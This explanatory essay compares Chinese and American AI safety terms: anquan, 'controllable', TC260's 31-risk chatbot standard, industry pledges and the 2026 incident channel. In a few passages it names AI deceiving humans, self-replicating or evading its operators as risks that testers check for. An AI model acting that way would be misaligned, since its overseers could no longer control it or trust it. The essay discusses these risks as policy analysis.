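# Shared AI safety vocabulary in Chinese and American policy

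## What a shared term has to do, and who speaks for each side

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or people losing the ability to direct or stop a system. China and the United States are the two leading builders of AI systems, and their governments first held talks on the dangers in May 2024. The officials, advisers and scientists involved in these contacts use a small set of English terms: "safety", "safe and controllable", "loss of control", "human control", "red lines", "super intelligence" and "AI incident". Several of these translate Chinese terms that have their own history in law and party politics, and the same English word can mean different things in Beijing and Washington.

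Much of the Chinese vocabulary comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the Global Action Plan). A standards committee published the Framework in September 2024 (Framework 1.0) and revised it in September 2025 (Framework 2.0). American vocabulary is less settled. In September 2026 the Trump administration even replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence", or SI.

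### Why rivals argue over words

Allies can tolerate a vague term because either side can clarify it later, but rivals look first at who would gain. American companies have had the most capable models, so when American officials propose a limit, their Chinese counterparts can take it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

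Americans can also be suspicious, seeing a request for restraint from the country that is behind as a way to buy time. The same article describes a pattern in which Chinese negotiators win concessions by pleading that their country is behind. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity negotiations, which Washington now sees as having left American companies worse off.

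Both suspicions were present when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The reporter did not name the four, and the account leans towards American disappointment, but the public statements support it. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) that the US National Security Council stressed "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese government stressed its protest against American "restrictions and pressure".

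### Three tests for a term

A term is useful between these two governments to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Both governments use it officially, in texts they are prepared to answer for.
2. Both mean the same event or the same duty by it.
3. Neither hears in it a claim to advantage or a demand for concession.

A term that meets the first condition but fails the second is probably the most dangerous kind, because both sides can sign a text that uses it and wrongly believe they have agreed. The third condition is a matter of degree, and how well a term meets it changes with the competition between the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Donald Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks.

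One example is the phrase "slow down development", which neither government adopted. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered a question about the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

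It was also unclear what the phrase would require anyone to do. A slowdown might mean smaller training runs, later releases or fewer chips, and each would affect the two countries differently. Amodei also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so American companies would be slowing voluntarily, while Chinese companies would also be forced to slow by the restrictions. Describing the difficulty for China to The Korea Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety consists of if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

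The phrase failed on advantage in both countries. Trump saw it as a gift to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who rejected Amodei's proposal and also said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China. China Daily, another state newspaper, claimed that the campaign was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Yet the same China Daily article favoured cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. The newspaper objected much more to the proposal and its associations than to the underlying worry.

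Both governments officially use a shared term for "tell each other about serious accidents", apart from the name of the technology. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same channel for "AI incidents".

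The meaning of "incident" is not yet settled. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, wondered whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would still have to make its own large companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on the threshold for notifying each other.

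As for advantage, a notice about an accident doesn't take chips from either side or slow its research, and it helps both sides avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Some wariness remains because an accident report can reveal how a system works. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supported exchanges on incident reporting, on condition that they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Negotiators can work on a condition like reciprocity, but "slow down" gave them nothing comparable to work on.

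### How much a Chinese text weighs

Whether a government "officially uses" a term depends on which text you consult. In China, the most authoritative texts are those that the Communist Party's leaders have approved together, such as Party Congress reports and five-year plans. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, attributes their authority to the long process of building consensus. A Party Congress report goes through several thousand suggested revisions in about a year.

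Xi's remarks rank next for most purposes, and lower officials take their wording from them. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A foreign ministry readout, the official summary of a meeting, has less standing inside the party but is the best evidence of what China has told another state it accepts. Speeches by other senior officials need more careful interpretation. Writing about Taiwan policy, China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, advised comparing such speeches with the party's more authoritative statements before concluding that the tone has changed.

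Most of the detailed language on AI safety comes from lower-level bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, can issue binding rules, and did so for generative AI services in 2023. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards and guidance. It published both versions of the Framework, which are guidance rather than law, so a company that ignores one of their definitions does not in itself break a rule. They are still good evidence of how Chinese regulators and their technical advisers classify risks.

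Think-tank reports and scientists' statements are not binding. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its May 2026 survey of Chinese experts, the newsletter aisafetychina warned that the experts' views are not government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. A Chinese scientist's signature on a statement about "red lines" is useful evidence that the phrase can be used in China, but it falls well short of a commitment.

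### Set phrases

In Chinese politics, a set phrase (*tifa*, 提法) is wording that the party leadership has fixed and that officials repeat exactly. China Media Project's *watchwords the life of the party* (2012) describes such phrases as always used deliberately and "never profligately". Wang lists four signs of a set phrase: it expresses a political judgment in words that party media repeat verbatim, it can be traced to a leader or leading institution, it appears in party documents, and it often reconciles two conflicting aims.

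Repeating the party's wording is one way officials show loyalty, so a changed word stands out. Before 2013 the party described the role of markets in allocating resources as "fundamental", and after that year's reforms it called the role "decisive". As Wang recounts, party outlets explained the change at length because the new word, which an outsider might take for a synonym, signaled a different policy on how far the state should interfere.

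The AI texts have formulas of this type. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi put forward and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Foreign Minister Wang Yi used almost the same words five months later. Inside the party, the phrase belongs to a family of phrases on development and security that leaders have argued over, and it is a warning to officials not to pursue either goal at the other's expense. A Western reader would take it as a platitude about balance.

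Repetition alone is weak evidence that a line is a set phrase. Wang Yi also said in March 2024 that "brakes should be checked before setting off", and China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, repeated the image in May 2026. The line is a favourite of Chinese diplomats, but under the RAND criteria it would have to appear in party documents to count as a set phrase.

A set phrase can also pass from one country to the other. In May 2026, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks called for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. By September, the White House fact sheet contained a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account of the November meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi using nearly identical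 language. The phrase appears to be Chinese in origin. Chinese officials will treat it as fixed wording, while the Americans who agreed to it may regard it as a courtesy.

### How much an American text weighs

American officials have no equivalent discipline, and their texts can contradict each other within a week. Presidential remarks carry the most political weight and are the least careful. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to develop and manage AI and to keep it under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) includes both statements, and Xi's gives little support to Trump's account of China's position.

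A White House fact sheet is more carefully considered, but it is still one government's account of a meeting. According to the September fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Department directives, such as the Defense Department's on autonomous weapons, bind the department's own staff until revised. Agency guidance is usually voluntary for companies. The most important agency here is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and works on standards for them.

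All of these can change with an administration, or faster. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China and found little interest, until alarm over Anthropic's powerful Mythos model in spring 2026 reversed the administration's attitude. Vocabulary can change as quickly. Soon after Trump declared that all US documents would use "SI", the US government-funded broadcaster VOA was describing the software company Hugging Face as an "SI platform". An American term in official use today is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting position than a Chinese set phrase.

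### Official English and independent translation

Chinese ministries publish their own English versions of many texts. An official English version shows what the government wants foreigners to read, and an American negotiator can quote it back. It can also obscure the Chinese wording. *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has "Ensure Safety" in its title and "development and security" in its text. Both English nouns translate *anquan* (安全), which covers freedom from accidents as well as protection from enemies. A later English text from the ministry used both adjectives, promising AI that is "safe, secure and controllable".

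Independent translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford University's DigiChina project translate Chinese policy documents for readers who need to know which Chinese word was used. They can add a note where a term could be translated into English in more than one way. Their translations are often more revealing than official ones but have no official standing. Chinese officials are not bound by an American translator's choice of English word, so only the Chinese original can settle a dispute.

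Small differences in English can mislead even when both versions are respectable. Xi wanted "the development of AI" to always be under human control in AFP's English version of his remarks in Washington, but he wanted AI itself to be under control in the Global Times' English version of his remarks in Shenzhen. Control over how people develop a technology is a broader idea than control over a running machine. Readers can't tell from the English alone whether Xi changed his wording or two translators handled the same phrase differently.

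### Track 1 and Track 2

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. The Geneva meeting of 2024 was Track 1, and so is the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts who may advise their governments but cannot make commitments for them.

The longest-running Track 2 channel on AI and national security is between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had met nine times by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels, and its published list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". People like these are close enough to officials to be worth hearing, but because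 they speak unofficially, they can try out ideas that a diplomat would have to clear first.

One of their projects was a joint glossary. The two teams compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to negotiate a common one, as Brookings explained in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The participants also reported an understanding that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed much the same principle in Peru in November 2024. This sequence is consistent with the claim that Track 2 talks prepare the ground for Track 1, but it does not show that the leaders needed those talks to reach agreement.

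## Safety, security and the Chinese word anquan

English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" to mean avoiding harm that nobody intended, such as a medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose, and "security" to mean protection from people who intend harm, such as a spy copying a company's model. Some cases fall under both terms, including a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon. *Anquan* covers all of these cases, so anyone translating a Chinese AI policy into English has to decide which kind of harm its drafters had in mind.

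### Three phrases and their translations

In July 2024 the leaders of the Communist Party of China (CPC) held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. One clause of their decision called for a system to regulate AI *anquan*. The party's Institute of Party History and Literature translated the word as "safety" in the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (CPC Central Committee, 2024). *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, also used "safety" but translated the rest of the clause more directly. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) used "security".

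In February of that year TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had published requirements for companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The drafters used "security" in their English title, while CSET titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In December, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose English version used both "safety" and "security", according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025), also for Carnegie, translated the pledge's title with "safety" alone.

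| Chinese | English from the Chinese side | Independent English |
|---|---|---|
| 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (*jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*) | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" (Sheehan); "AI security supervision system" (Bloomberg) |
| 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 (*shengchengshi rengong zhineng fuwu anquan jiben yaoqiu*) | "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service" | "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" (CSET) |
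| 人工智能安全承诺 (*rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo*) | "AI safety and security" (in the English version of the pledge) | "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" (Singer) |

Within one year, Chinese institutions translated *anquan* as "safety", as "security" and as both. CSET's translators explained in a note that they departed from the drafters' own title because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, whereas "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage. That reading is defensible for most of the document, but it fits less well with the first risk listed, incitement to subvert state power, which a Chinese regulator would see as a threat to the political system.

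Some translators render *anquan* as "safety/security", which is ugly but alerts readers that the word could mean either. Sheehan does this wherever the context leaves the meaning open. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, does it when translating the titles of Chinese sources.

In the Chinese text of the Third Plenum document, the paragraph containing the AI clause uses *anquan* seven times. The CPC Central Committee's official English translation uses "security" in public security and cybersecurity, and "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, emergency response and AI. It translates *shengwu anquan* (生物安全), "biological *anquan*", as "biosafety and biosecurity". An English reader could easily infer that the party had sorted its hazards into two kinds, but the translators introduced that distinction.

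The distinction between safety and security also disappears when English is translated into Chinese. CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a preview of a meeting of the world's AI safety institutes, translates "AI Safety Institute" with *anquan*, and the same characters could also mean "AI Security Institute". The preview gives the meeting's aim as AI that is *anquan*, reliable (*kekao*, 可靠) and trustworthy. This looks like a translation of "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, with "secure" changed to "reliable" because *anquan* had already been used for "safe".

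### What the party meant in July 2024

Sheehan inferred the meaning of the Third Plenum clause from its context. The clause appears in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph about disaster relief, food and drug safety, and the control of biological hazards. Generative AI appears in a separate paragraph on cyberspace governance, which also covers online public opinion. He concluded that the party leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, rather than chatbot output. He made the same point in an interview with the China Media Project.

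The placement is good evidence that the clause isn't about censorship, but weaker evidence that party leaders had runaway AI in mind. An official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which is the kind of disaster the surrounding paragraph describes. A later opinion article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, came closer to Western usage by calling for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan himself called the picture mixed.

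Later wording supports his reading somewhat. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the official summary called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Governments use the same measures against floods and epidemics. *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of the newsletter aisafetychina, described the summary as one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. DigiChina's *Forum* on the session translated its goal for AI as "beneficial, safe, and fair".

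Translators had earlier preferred "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used "AI security" throughout. CAICT divided AI *anquan* into three parts: the risks that AI creates, the use of AI to protect the state and society, and the management of both. The risks ranged from biased data and opaque algorithms to mass unemployment and threats to "political system security". The protective uses included detecting network intrusions, censoring information and monitoring public opinion. Western readers would not expect "safety" to include censorship, which helps explain the choice of "security".

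CAICT now treats AI *anquan* more as a field of its own. In the preface to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT says the field has more varied sources of risk than traditional network and data security, defences that are still exploratory and systems that are harder to test. This shows specialists separating AI's technical problems from older ones, but it doesn't show that *anquan* has lost its political meaning. The rules for chatbots are the best place to check whether it has.

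### The 31 risks in the generative AI standard

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration and include a safety assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission from an outside agency. TC260's 2024 document sets out how to do the assessment, and so gives *anquan* a working definition: an output is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups.

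| Group | Risks | Examples | Recommended minimum of test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | subverting state power, harming the country's image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
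| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or psychological counselling | 20 |

Much of this list would be familiar to the safety team of an American company, which also tries to stop its models from promoting terrorism, slandering people or leaking personal data. The Chinese regulator emphasizes a group of mostly political offences, which it lists first under the heading of "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Companies must also keep a library of keywords for filtering. TC260 recommends at least 10,000 keywords in all, with at least 200 for each risk in this group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

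The company builds a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks, with a recommended minimum of 2,000, and refreshes it, preferably every month. The figures in the table add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 concern core socialist values, and the company can distribute the rest of the bank as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and checks the model's answers by hand, by keyword and with an automatic classifier. At least 90 per cent of the answers must pass each check.

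Two banks of at least 500 questions each also test when a model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first bank, which contains questions it should not answer. The second bank contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample from it. A model that refuses every question that mentions Chinese politics therefore fails. The company has to make it answer these questions acceptably, which takes more control over the model than blocking the subjects would.

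Only one sentence, near the beginning of TC260's document, covers the kinds of dangers that worry Western safety researchers. In it, TC260 tells companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no question bank or pass mark to this sentence. The document's list of 31 risks does not mention self-replication or weapons.

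TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the first draft, from May 2024, left out the language on long-term risks. The finished standard took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the China Media Project, it keeps the 31 risks and the bank of at least 2,000 questions, with core socialist values still at the top. Chinese regulators have thus kept the political part of *anquan* through each revision but dropped the sentence on catastrophe from at least one.

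### Did the companies promise the same thing?

The December 2024 pledge is the main evidence in a debate over whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge, and CAICT announced it. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy texts, companies pledged to set up risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and do safety research. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu.

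Scott Singer compared this text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, most of them Western, had signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. He found similar promises and, in places, identical language. Both groups promised to "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to be open about what the models can and can't do. Singer thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. He also saw a familiar pattern, in which China starts a domestic project in party language before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, in November 2023.

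Singer also noted that the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, with each company saying what level of danger would be too much and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The Chinese companies made no such promise, although they said more about data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggested that Beijing, eager to show that it welcomed AI, might have found red lines too restrictive.

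This difference matters more than he allowed. A company can use red-teaming to look for bioweapon recipes or for criticism of the party. The thresholds tie the Seoul text to catastrophe. Without them, the resemblance is mostly in how companies will test, and the shared wording doesn't specify what they will test for.

Colville thinks the domestic rules do show what the signatories meant by "safety". He found that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the national standard, and that they all knew what "safety" testing would involve when they signed, because the standard had been in preparation since February 2024. He also examined a set of sample questions that a body central to the drafting had helped create. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity".

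He then tried three Chinese chatbots. When asked in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock statements about government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government's work. A few questions to three models are enough to show political rules shaping answers that foreigners receive, but such a small test couldn't have shown whether the same companies also test for weapons or deception.

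The overlap in drafting is weaker evidence than it appears. A company that must pass a test has commercial reasons to help write it, whatever else its engineers worry about. TC260's list of drafters for the 2024 version includes a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as one would expect for a censorship standard, but also Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the laboratory built a safety benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

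Both men could cite Zhipu as evidence, which shows how little a company's name on a document proves. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024, and its chief executive signed a scientists' statement on dangers that AI development should never approach. The company also signed the December pledge and helped draft the 2024 standard. But when Colville asked its chatbot about Taiwan's democratisation, the output was a denial that any such process existed.

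### Evidence that would settle it

Conduct that the filing system doesn't already require would be better evidence. A signatory that uses "safety" to mean catastrophic risk would name the capabilities it fears, such as a model's ability to give expert help with a pathogen or evade its operators. It would publish test results for those capabilities, including bad ones, and say in advance what result would stop a release. The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a profitable model because of such a result.

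On this measure, Chinese scientists had a better record than Chinese companies when Sheehan surveyed the field in 2024. Gao Wen, who directs a major state-backed laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, warned in a 2021 paper that self-improving AI would by default be catastrophic. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, put his name to a paper that raised the possibility of human extinction. Most of the technical safety research came from universities, and the leading companies had published little compared with their American counterparts.

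The industry has since moved some way towards Singer's reading. In July 2025 CAICT and its partners issued *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, an expanded version of the pledge that adds promises to guard against frontier AI risks and to cooperate internationally. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing, and the new pledge's value depends on what companies disclose. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in Framework 2.0, which was published that September.

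A company can guard against both bioweapons and dissent, and Chinese testers already check for both kinds of risk. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes FlagEval, a testing platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it could help with a cyberattack. CAICT's platform tests for gender bias and offences against "public order and morality", and for signs that a model is demanding rights or is hostile to humans. Colville's own organisation, China Media Project, accepts that the wider fears are real. Its *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported that Politburo members as well as scientists had acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity.

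The two meanings do compete for attention, and the political one has an advantage because a company can't launch without satisfying it. They also contradict each other at one point. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists the possible use of AI by authoritarian governments to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, some of what the Chinese standard requires in the name of *anquan* is itself a danger. No choice of English word will reconcile the two positions, so negotiators would do better to leave political content out of any joint definition.

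Colville is persuasive about what Chinese law requires companies to do in the name of safety. Singer argues that these companies are willing to promise more than the law requires, and the 2025 additions have strengthened his argument since he wrote. An American official who reads "AI safety testing" in a Chinese text should still assume that it includes political tests and ask separately about weapons, deception and loss of control.

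### Safety loses its place in Washington

American usage has been unstable too. At the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023, "safety" already included much that other officials would call security, such as the risk of AI helping people develop weapons.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the institute's new name, CAISI, and complained that censorship and regulation had been passing as national security. For this administration, "safety" had come to suggest hesitation, regulation and interference with speech. The last of these is also Colville's complaint about *anquan*. Critics in both countries suspect that "safety" is a cover for political control of speech.

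CAISI's work changed less than its name. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which a safety institute would also have tested for. He also told it to look for back doors and malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, which makes the new emphasis on security harder to share with China. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models later that year, it also measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Both governments therefore now test models for political content, and each is guarding against the other's.

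Meanwhile, China was using "safety", a word that Washington had favored in 2024 but dropped in 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself to foreigners as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its English name puts "safety" first, but its Chinese name calls it a "research network" and puts development before *anquan*.

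"Security" is now easier to use than "safety" within each government. An American official can say it without sounding like a regulator, and a Chinese official gives up nothing by accepting it, because the Chinese text will say *anquan* either way. Between the two governments, the word works for one class of danger, criminals or terrorists who use AI to build weapons or attack computer systems, because both governments want to stop them. It works badly for accidents and for machines that escape control, where there may be no enemy. Each side also associates the word with threats from the other. Washington restricts China's access to chips on national security grounds, and in Beijing *anquan* includes protecting the party's rule from foreign ideas.

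Using both words avoids some of this. The companies' 2025 pledge has "Security and Safety" in its official English title, and the foreign ministry and Biden's executive order have also used both adjectives. A Chinese drafter gives up nothing by using the pair, but it leaves open which harms the signatories mean. When the two governments announced their communication channel in September 2026, they named it after "incidents" and used neither word.

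## "Safe and controllable" and the meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese foreign ministry has promised "safe, secure and controllable" AI. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is as hard to interpret as *anquan*. Like the English word, it doesn't specify who does the controlling, and Chinese officials apply it to at least three things.

"Controllable" can describe a machine that its operators can direct, correct and switch off, which is the meaning a Western AI researcher would assume. In *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", it refers to the country's control over its supply chain, and a chip or an operating system qualifies if China can make and run it without foreign suppliers. *Kekong* can also describe a technology that the party-state can supervise, because officials can inspect it, license it and stop it from spreading content they forbid.

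A system can be controllable in one of these ways and not in another. A chatbot running on American chips may do exactly what its operators want, but it still depends on a foreign supplier. Operators could still lose control of a model built entirely from Chinese parts. A model that anyone can download may follow the instructions of whoever runs it, which makes it harder for the state to supervise.

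### The bank technology rules of 2014–2015

American officials were arguing about the word "controllable" years before they discussed AI with China. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission issued an opinion on banks' use of *anquan kekong* (安全可控) information technology. It issued guidelines on 26 December, according to 經貿法訊 (2015), a trade law newsletter from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. American companies and officials usually translated the phrase as "secure and controllable".

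The regulator had reason to worry about foreign equipment. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had recently disclosed that American intelligence agencies planted code in exported technology to spy on targets abroad. A bank that bought an American server therefore could not be sure who else had access to it.

But the rules went well beyond looking for hidden code. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015), a law firm's summary of a review by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists what suppliers of certain products appeared to face. They would have to:

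- disclose their source code to the Chinese authorities;
- use intellectual property that a Chinese person or entity owned or controlled;
- buy from "controllable" supply chains, which might mean more local vendors;
- set up service centres and do research and development in China.

By 2019, 75 per cent of the technology that financial institutions used was supposed to be "secure and controllable". All new servers, desktops and laptops had to qualify, as did half of new tablets and smartphones, according to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015).

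The demands for Chinese intellectual property and local vendors were about supply, while the demand for source code gave the state a means of supervision. The demands had little to do with whether a bank's own staff could control its computers, which is the meaning of "controllable" closest to AI safety.

In a March 2015 filing at the World Trade Organization, the United States asked, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?" It also asked what made software "indigenous": whether Chinese nationals had to write most of the code, or whether the software had to be written or copyrighted in China. The United States accepted China's right to improve its cybersecurity, but asked whether China ruled out the possibility of a foreign product being more secure than a Chinese one.

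American officials were blunter in public. Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative, called the rules "protectionism", according to International Business Times, which put the Chinese banking technology market at $20 billion. Reuters (2015) reported that his deputy, Robert Holleyman, said Chinese officials would be able to keep the keys to secure systems and American suppliers of technology and cash machines would largely lose the market. *Global push aims to change China's mind on bank rules* (Hughes, 2015) reported that suppliers would also have to adopt Chinese encryption algorithms, and that Japan and the European Union had joined the American campaign.

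Besides worrying about sales, suppliers feared they might have to transfer ownership of their intellectual property to Chinese entities, KSL reported. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said many American chief executives were avoiding China or planning to reduce their exposure there, partly because they feared the rules favoured local companies, according to NDTV.

The industry's letters to the regulator were more conciliatory. One, published by SIFMA (2017), an American securities industry association, supported China's wish for "a secure operating environment for banks". Another, publicised by the business association USCIB, urged the regulator to avoid "exclusive use of localized solutions". The companies could accept "secure" but not a definition of "controllable" that depended on the supplier's nationality.

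China suspended the guidelines on 13 April 2015. Zhao Zeliang, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, told foreign trade associations that parts of them were out of line with China's national principles and positions, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. He added that the government would still require the banking regulator to improve the security of banks' technology.

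At a trade meeting in Guangzhou that November, China confirmed the suspension and promised to publish a revised draft for comment. USTR's *U.S. Fact Sheet* on the meeting also records a statement that banks in both countries could buy technology products regardless of their country of origin. The two governments committed not to "unnecessarily" limit foreign suppliers' commercial sales through their security rules or "unnecessarily" impose conditions based on nationality. Under this wording, each government could still decide that a restriction was necessary.

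This settlement limited what China could do in the name of *anquan kekong* but did not define the phrase. China made further commitments on its "secure and controllable" policies in 2016, according to a USTR report to Congress republished by the USC US-China Institute. But the next year USTR objected to the policies more stridently, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR targets Chinese barriers to digital trade*.

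USTR again listed "secure and controllable" policies among its concerns in its April 2026 annual review of intellectual property, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). The policies are one item in a long list, which suggests a long-standing complaint more than a new dispute. Still, at least one American agency is tracking the phrase, as a market access issue.

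### Xi's two uses of "controllable" in April 2025

Xi used *kekong* in two senses at the 25 April 2025 Politburo study session on AI. The Chinese readout from the CPC Central Committee puts them in separate paragraphs, one about building AI and the other about its risks.

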